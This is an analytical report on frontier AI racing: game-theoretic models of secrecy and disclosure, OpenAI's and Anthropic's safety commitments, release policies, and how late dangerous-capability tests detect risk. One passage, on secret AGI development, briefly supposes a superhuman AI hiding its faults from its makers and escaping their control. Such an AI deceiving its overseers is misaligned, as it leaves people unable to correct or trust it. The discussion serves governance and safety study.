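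A company can gain from revealing its internal progress, because its rivals then have less reason to race as a precaution. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having evaluators such as METR work inside the company and track its research. OpenAI has begun something similar. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This could help outsiders judge how careful OpenAI is. To support pacing as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, rivals would also have to learn how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are.

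The attack on Hugging Face clearly disproved the assumption that unreleased AI systems are harmless. They may also be valuable before release, if a company uses them to build their successors. A secret lead would then grow faster than it does in the model, and pacing would probably be harder to sustain.

### Whether falling behind makes people take risks

If a company that falls behind becomes less careful, a careful leader might make its rivals more dangerous just by staying ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied this with volunteers recruited online.

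Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 and Safe earned 1; against an Unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending with each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which participants split if they tied.

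Anyone who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe. For someone who had chosen Unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions, from the second round onward, by 338 of the 471 people recruited. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% maximum, and their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe more often than the others.

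The finding about falling behind came from exploratory analysis. In one of the two most detailed regressions, each extra step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out each participant's first choice, the association was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). In two simpler regressions, being ahead was instead associated with more Unsafe choices, though neither result was significant at the 5% level. This is suggestive evidence at best, and the paper's title overstates it.

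The evidence that participants copied their rivals is better. In the detailed regressions, a participant who had chosen Safe and was in an average position relative to the rival had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The type of regression planned in advance showed a smaller association (p = 0.057). Such copying resembles behavior in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. It also suggests that a careful leader may not stay careful once a rival starts taking risks.

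Strangers playing for small sums may behave differently from companies. The setback in this experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and people could well be less careful when most of the harm falls on outsiders.

### Relative position and enmity

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) presents a theoretical model of when the player that is behind takes risks. Two states compete to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each gains knowledge by chance over time and can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. If there is a disaster, both states get a utility of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that the draft calls enmity. If e is close to 1, a state regards its rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster.

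A close race can be safer or more dangerous than a wide gap, depending on the enmity between the states and how well the lagging state's technology works. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state has little chance of winning with its current technology, it waits. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous because that state starts to use the technology. If enmity is high and its current technology works fairly well, the lagging state takes the risk of using it immediately. Catching up then makes the race safer because the state can get the same performance from technology it understands better. In one of the draft's illustrations, an attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge causes a disaster 11% of the time, compared with 1% for an attempt one level below.

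Making the technology safer can also make disaster more likely. In an example with enmity of 0.3, a state that is behind does not use its best version if doing so carries an 18% risk of disaster, but does if the risk falls below about 17%. This small improvement in safety raises the overall risk because it leads to more attempts.

Stafford and colleagues wrote about states, and most companies would survive a rival's success better than a country would survive defeat. But a company can have high enmity in this sense without any hostility, if its managers think it would be terrible for a careless rival to win. Telling staff that only their own company can be trusted to lead may therefore encourage the corner-cutting that a careful leader was supposed to prevent. In the draft's model, lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster in the safest available equilibrium, while safety improvements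 and changes in the size of the gap can each raise or lower it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, a statement of principles first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a race without time for safety precautions.

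This would solve part of the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since a leader could slow down without fearing that this particular rival would overtake it. But OpenAI named nobody to decide whether the rival shared its values, took safety seriously or was close enough to AGI. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, so in practice OpenAI would judge for itself whether to give up its business.

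In 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomes this as a renewal of the promise, but argues that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which doesn't include it.

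OpenAI's non-profit foundation is the most obvious candidate to judge whether OpenAI should stop, since it appoints the company's directors. But as of September 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation would also have a great deal to lose by deciding that OpenAI should stop, because it owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

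*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement by OpenAI's chief executive, left out the Charter's promise. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, with no stated trigger. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right in practice, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, and the company had adopted it at the attorneys general's request. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI whether it still stood by the promise and how it would carry it out.

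OpenAI has also become more positive about competition. In its Charter it feared a race, but its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, says competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The second point is a serious objection to wanting any single company to lead, even a careful one. A company far ahead would have time for safety work, but outsiders would have little power to make it use that time well.

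OpenAI has never publicly announced that a rival met the condition. Its leaders did consider joining Anthropic in 2023, after the board fired Altman. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew reports co-founder Ilya Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea, which could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. But the talks grew out of a leadership crisis at OpenAI, and Altman soon returned.

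By 2026 the promise was hard to apply, even for a company that wanted to keep it. OpenAI was announcing an "AGI era", so a two-year horizon no longer excluded much. But several companies were roughly level, and when no project is clearly ahead, each company can reasonably say that the others should stop.

### Anthropic's early Claude

Anthropic followed a different norm in 2022, under which a company that is ahead should avoid being the first to show the public what its model can do. It later explained that it had trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the development of AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, when, by its own account, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

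Anthropic judged when the gap was too large and when it had closed enough. Outsiders could not check either judgment at the time because they had no access to the model. But waiting did hurt the company, since ChatGPT came out first and won the public's attention, and this makes the delay better evidence of restraint than a written promise.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have postponed the rush that followed ChatGPT by several months, but it could not prevent the rush, because OpenAI was free to release first and did. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, Anthropic held back without any assurance that its rival would do the same, and while the model stayed private, OpenAI could not see that restraint and respond to it. By delaying, Anthropic also gave up the chance to set expectations. If an early Claude had been the first popular chatbot, it is impossible to know whether other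 companies would have copied Anthropic's precautions or just hurried sooner.

### The race to the top

Anthropic now relies more on setting an example. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". A company at the frontier adopts a good safety practice, customers and prospective employees come to expect it, and rivals copy it to avoid looking worse. Few people imitate a firm that is losing, so a careful company has a reason to keep up with the frontier, and sometimes to lead it.

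The best evidence for this argument is the spread of written safety policies. Anthropic published one with capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, but governments were also asking for such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including some that had shown little sign of copying Anthropic, promised to publish them.

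Nobody can say whether the race to the top has succeeded or failed, and Anthropic has not named a result that would make it stop competing. Customers and employees can reward a company for a policy they can read, but they can't easily check whether the company follows it for a model that is still private. Companies can also copy lower standards. OpenAI's policy, adopted in April 2025, allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

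## What secrecy does to rivals and to the public

A company that keeps a model private hides it from both its rivals and the public. A rival that learned how capable the model was might hurry, cut its own safety work, or realize that it was too far behind to gain by taking risks. If the public knew about the model, people could prepare for what it can do and look for faults that the company had missed. Secrecy may therefore keep rivals from rushing but make it harder for the public to prepare and to find faults.

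### The curse of too much information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams racing to build the first powerful AI are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Knowing every team's capability can be more dangerous than each team knowing only its own.

In their model, each team has a random capability x between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is x − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, e is enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.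 Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so capability matters more relative to skipping precautions when μ is larger.

In the first case, neither of two teams knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by d × es/μ. The cut also lowers that payoff by d/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway and its AI is now more dangerous. Both teams choose the level at which the gain and loss are equal, s = μ/(2e), up to the maximum of 1.

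Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Cutting precautions hurts a team only if it wins, so a weak team, which seldom wins, has less to lose by cutting them. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the safety level depends on the gap between them, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the weaker team has to go below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the weaker team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can within that limit. If the teams are equally capable, it takes none.

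Averaging over all the capabilities the two teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With e = 1 and μ = 2, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take every precaution. A team that learns only its own capability, and finds it is average, takes only half of them. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes every precaution only if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races.

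Private knowledge is dangerous only when the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. With public knowledge, two strong teams are as dangerous as two weak ones if they are equally able. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/μ², but the chance that they are close in ability shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Public knowledge is therefore riskier when ability matters a lot. It can be safer when μ and enmity are both low, as in the last row, because a small gap in ability is then enough to deter the weaker team.

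A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities learns how capable the model is, so keeping everyone ignorant isn't practical. Companies and governments can realistically choose only whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public, and either can turn out better. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore the agreements that might end the race.

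### When a small lead decides less

In *Racing to the Precipice* the better score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states with scores k₁ and k₂ compete, and the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

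The effect is easiest to see when two states know that they are equally capable, which is the most dangerous case under public information. If enmity is 1, a state that lowers s by a tiny d raises its chance of winning by md/4. This adds mds/4 to its expected payoff, while the lower s subtracts d/2, as before. The gain and loss are equal at s = 2/m, so both states choose that value, or 1 if 2/m is greater than 1.

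| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Even bitter rivals who know they are level take every precaution if cutting corners would barely improve their chances.

Publicity can also discourage risk-taking, because a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble, while one that merely fears it is behind may take risks it would otherwise avoid. This benefit exceeds the harm only when decisiveness is low. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration, with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the harm becomes larger at about m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. With the same enmity and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% under both private and public knowledge, so publicity does almost no extra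 harm in this illustration even when the better score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match the theory to several historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet satellite Sputnik demonstrated a real but slight lead, and it also sped up the American programme. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

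These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because each has other possible explanations. Still, the missile race suggests that a boast nobody can check may be worse than either silence or proof. The same may be true when AI companies hint at what their unreleased models can do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology can fail too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. This raises the risk whether capabilities are hidden or public, so it matters more for the total danger than for the choice between secrecy and disclosure. The version in which losers can also cause disasters probably fits AI companies better, since a model doesn't have to win a race to cause an accident.

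Both models leave out time. The teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much to cut them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep responding to each other, and a firm can slow down safely because it can see its rival's capability. Companies that release new AI models every few months are closer to that situation, which seems the best reason to doubt that the curse of information fully applies to them.

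Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Competition for customers looks fairly indecisive, given how well Google recovered from coming second. But a company that expects the first AI able to do its own research to gain a permanent lead will act as if the race were highly decisive. Since the leading companies are roughly level, that belief would make it dangerous for them to know one another's position. They already know a lot about it from testing each other's released models, so secrecy hides only the most recent progress.

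Disclosure still leaves some uncertainty. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so two sides may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Experiments haven't settled the matter. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk participants faced, not what participants knew about each other.

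### Release as a way of informing the public

Releasing a model is a form of disclosure to the public, and often a better one than a report. People who use the model find out what it does on their own tasks, and thousands of them will try things no tester thought of.

OpenAI bases its policy of "iterative deployment" on this idea. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump, from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. If that were right, people would learn little about AGI from using today's models, and it would make sense to treat each model with more caution than its apparent power called for. OpenAI says it took this approach when it held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. By releasing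 them one at a time, it hopes to learn about misuse, give society time to adapt and let people benefit sooner.

Secrecy can turn steady progress inside a company into a sudden jump for the public. If a company keeps its models private for a year instead of releasing one every three months, the public has to adjust to a year's progress at once rather than three months' progress at a time. The jump is larger if the private models speed up the company's research.

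Some evidence suggests that real use reveals faults that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks exposed kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI considers this further support for iterative deployment. It is good evidence for extending access in steps, but weaker evidence about whether the public needed the model, because people inside the company found the faults.

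The argument also gives little guidance on how cautious each step should be. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought its statement biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. GPT-2 is an odd example of the approach OpenAI says it has left behind, since the company released it in four steps and could learn from each. Iterative deployment allows long pauses between steps, but a company under competitive pressure has a reason to prefer short ones.

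Bostrom gives another reason to involve outsiders. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether their system works but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders could correct that bias. They may also care more about safety than about the company's success, since everyone shares the benefits of safety while the company keeps most of the benefits of a more capable model. If so, involving more people would help safety work more than capability work. Bostrom offers this as a plausible guess and adds that the effect could be the reverse for an unusually careful and altruistic developer.

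### The case against building AGI in secret

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new frontier ability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expected them to keep AGI secret for longer. He thought they would fear public backlash and government intervention as well as competition, and could meanwhile use the AGI to build more powerful successors.

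A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up with a superhuman system that they wrongly believed they controlled. Many independent people need to look for faults in a system that hides them from its makers, and secrecy would keep those people away. If the small group did control the system, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it.

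Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because, much like Armstrong and colleagues, he feared that it would intensify the race and that someone who cut corners would win. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals were already going about as fast as they could. He also expects China's government to learn through spying whatever the American public is not told, just as the Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb project while most of Congress knew nothing about it.

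The claim about speed is the weakest part. Spying might inform a foreign government without informing another American company. And a rival that is already developing as fast as it can may still have safety work left to cut, which is the danger *Racing to the Precipice* describes. The argument about who checks the system doesn't depend on speed, because even if secrecy slowed rivals a little, it would leave very few people to find a fault that could affect everyone.

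### What disclosure costs

When a company publishes its methods, competitors can copy them. Bostrom argued that this tightens the race, which can prevent the leader from pausing and makes it harder to use safety measures that reduce its AI's effectiveness. His example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that handicap for a while, but one in a close race could not. Copying could also spread faults, because systems built from the same code may all fail in the same way.

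A hosted release gives away less, but it still shows competitors that an ability is achievable and lets them study the model's answers. It also lets people misuse the model, and the company learns about some kinds of misuse only after someone has been harmed. That may be acceptable for spam, but it is a bad way to learn that a model can shut down a hospital. OpenAI says the risks of some future model may outweigh its benefits, in which case it might limit access to trusted users or release only the tools that the AI had developed.

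ChatGPT's release taught millions of people what language models could do, years before models became much more powerful, but it also led Google to shorten its reviews. OpenAI compares the release to a Rorschach test because observers who expected AI to advance in a jump saw it as a setback for safety, while those who expected AI to advance in steps saw it as a chance to learn.

Even a rumour can make a company change its plans. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A company that can redirect researchers that quickly is not yet working as fast as it can on everything.

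### Disclosing without releasing

A company can tell people about a model without giving them access to it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that if a private model puts the public at risk, the public deserves to know what the company is doing about it. Knowledge can also protect people directly. People who know that a model can produce convincing fake photographs can be suspicious of photographs, even if they never use the model. The evaluator doesn't want companies to publish everything immediately, and compares dangerous abilities to newly found software flaws, which researchers often report privately before announcing them.

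Test results are the most useful disclosure for people who have to defend themselves, but rivals also learn from them. Ding models a laboratory that can prove it has found a dangerous ability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can act on it. The warning contains nothing about the laboratory's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that it has fallen behind and speed up. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this and stay silent more often. The rival takes that into account, so it doesn't respond to every warning.

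In Ding's main numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the less advanced ones. A rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the warnings still reduce the risk of an accident by 0.024 percentage points. Larger rewards for reporting produce more warnings, but they also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. In the example, a large enough reward makes the warnings do more harm than good.

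Laboratories do better if they can also report confidentially to defenders. If a confidential warning is two-thirds as effective as a public one, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose the confidential route, and a rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points, more than six times as much as with public reporting alone. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on confidential reports staying confidential. But it gives a clear reason to send the details of a dangerous ability to the people who can fix the problem and to leave those details out of the announcement.

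Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It publicly described the model's capabilities and privately reported the unpatched security flaws. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding finds no public evidence that the presentation changed OpenAI's release schedule. Because Anthropic published test scores as well as a warning, rivals didn't have to infer much.

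Safety methods are easier to share. They help the public whichever company builds the next model, and outside researchers can check them. They also ease rivalry, because a rival that receives an effective safeguard that takes few resources to use no longer has to choose between using it and keeping up. In a summary of their research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest sharing safety knowledge even with the leader when several developers could each cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues' model gives reason for some caution, since making a technology slightly safer can tempt a lagging state to use it. Companies also have to leave out details that would help someone defeat the safeguard or build a more capable model.

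The case for publishing capability levels depends on the audience. The public almost always gains from knowing roughly what private models can do, because the next release is then less of a surprise. Rivals may become more careful if they learn they are far behind or that the leader has slowed down. They may become more reckless if they learn they are nearly level in a race that a small lead will decide. Because precise comparisons matter more to rivals than to the public, a company could publish a plain description of what its best private model can do and give exact scores to an auditor or regulator.

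| Disclosure | Effect on rivals | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | May reveal progress and speed them up | Helps defenders prepare, especially if they get the details privately |
| Safety methods | Make it cheaper for them to be careful | Let outsiders check and improve the safeguards |
| Capability levels | Can calm or intensify the race, depending on the gap and how decisive a small lead is | Make the next release less of a surprise |

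Kokotajlo would go further and require a company whose models had reached agreed capability scores to publish its internal models' best results on every important measure. He would also have companies publish their reasons for believing that they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticize those reasons openly. But people who use a model find faults that documents don't reveal, so he proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model that a company uses internally. With so many people involved, rivals would soon learn what the models could do. Thieves and spies would also have more accounts to attack, although the company would keep the weights.

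## What companies check before release, and when they hold a model back

Without that kind of outside access, the decision to release a model rests mostly on the developer's own tests and a safety policy it wrote itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same procedure. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with capability thresholds and add the safeguards that the policy requires. A named person or group then decides whether to go ahead, and the company publishes some of its reasoning.

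### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each kind of ability, a model reaches the High threshold if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, and the Critical threshold if it opens a route with no precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

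Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The company decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, which can accept them or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, and how well it works. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who have the final say and are also responsible for the company's income. A committee of the board oversees their decision.

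Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its rule was to "halt further development" until it had, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misbehaving models inside the company. But it argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be that a safeguard works. It is also unclear how many people do this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial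 Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that people trust enough to make sabotage possible, and one concerns the automation of research, especially AI research. None is specifically about cybersecurity. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and its riskiest internal ones, in which it must explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

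Anthropic's Risk Reports don't have to coincide with model releases, but the company promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Its policy guarantees an outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that helps govern the company can also ask for a review. The reviewers get 30 days to comment, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay a release until they do.

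Less is public about how Google decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body has to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before any broad release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, praises the tougher security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but calls the governance section thin and finds little outside accountability.

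### When a rival is less careful

The clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's less careful release applies to both High and Critical models, but OpenAI may lower its safeguards only for the kind of ability concerned. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. OpenAI's earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

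The clause makes some sense, because if anyone can already get a dangerous ability elsewhere, blocking it in one more product prevents little harm and drives away customers with legitimate uses for it. But the rival's model may be expensive or unreliable, or its developer may withdraw it a month later. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer would set the standard, since the others would only have to do slightly better.

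Anthropic's policy changed more fundamentally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The version of February 24, 2026 replaced this commitment with two lists, one of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and one of stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

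Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

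Neither promise applies if Anthropic and two competitors have highly capable models and one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Yet the formal models predict the most pressure to cut precautions in close races like this. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in an April update that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). If it relies heavily on the risks from rivals' models to justify going ahead, its board and the trust must both approve, and it must publish how its own risks and safeguards compare with its rivals'.

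Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. In Anthropic's defense, a promise to stop even if competitors don't is worth little if the company would break it under pressure, and the new policy at least states its conditions. But everyone could have seen Anthropic break the old policy, whereas the new one lets it continue if it judges that it has lost its lead, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment while the models are secret.

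According to ConductAtlas, Google also acknowledges in its framework that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

The law does little to hold companies to these promises. A passage of California's SB 53 that METR quotes requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the companies write the frameworks themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how it meets California and EU requirements. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. A promise to pause that appears only in a voluntary policy is therefore probably hard to enforce.

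### How long testing takes

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, while some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the whole testing period for one model against the shortest access to another. Companies also release models more often now, so each model differs less from the one before. OpenAI gave frequent releases as a reason for relying more on automated tests, with occasional slower studies to check that those tests still work.

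More recent testing periods, such as METR's four weeks with GPT-5, lie between these extremes. In 2026, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model's cyber abilities. Anyone testing the model with that warning in mind had at most 27 days before release, and OpenAI was changing the safeguards during that time.

Anthropic's original policy required a full assessment every three months. In 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favor frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones. Its review of the policy's first year also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.

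### Why tests find danger late

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what such tests can miss. The model places an AI system's danger on a single scale, and the testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. A test can't demonstrate an ability that the system lacks, so the estimate is never higher than the true level, but it can easily be lower.

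How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, which can differ from one level of danger to another. If the sensitivity is a constant k above some threshold T, the chance that the tests reveal that the system has crossed T is

1 − exp(−k(y − T)).

At the moment of crossing, y equals T and the chance is zero. It rises as the system moves further past the threshold. If the testers run the same tests on each new system, they detect the crossing on average when the systems are 1/k past the threshold. Some invented values show how much sensitivity matters:

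| Sensitivity k | Chance of detection 0.5 past the threshold | 1 past | 2 past | Average distance past the threshold at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 86% | 98% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 39% | 63% | 86% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 22% | 39% | 4 |

The formula has no term for testing time, but a short testing period lowers the testers' sensitivity, k, because in only a few days they can run fewer tests, and mostly easy ones. Suppose danger rises by one unit every three months. Testers with a sensitivity of 1 would detect the crossing three months late on average, and those with a sensitivity of 0.25 would detect it a year late. By then the company might have released several more models.

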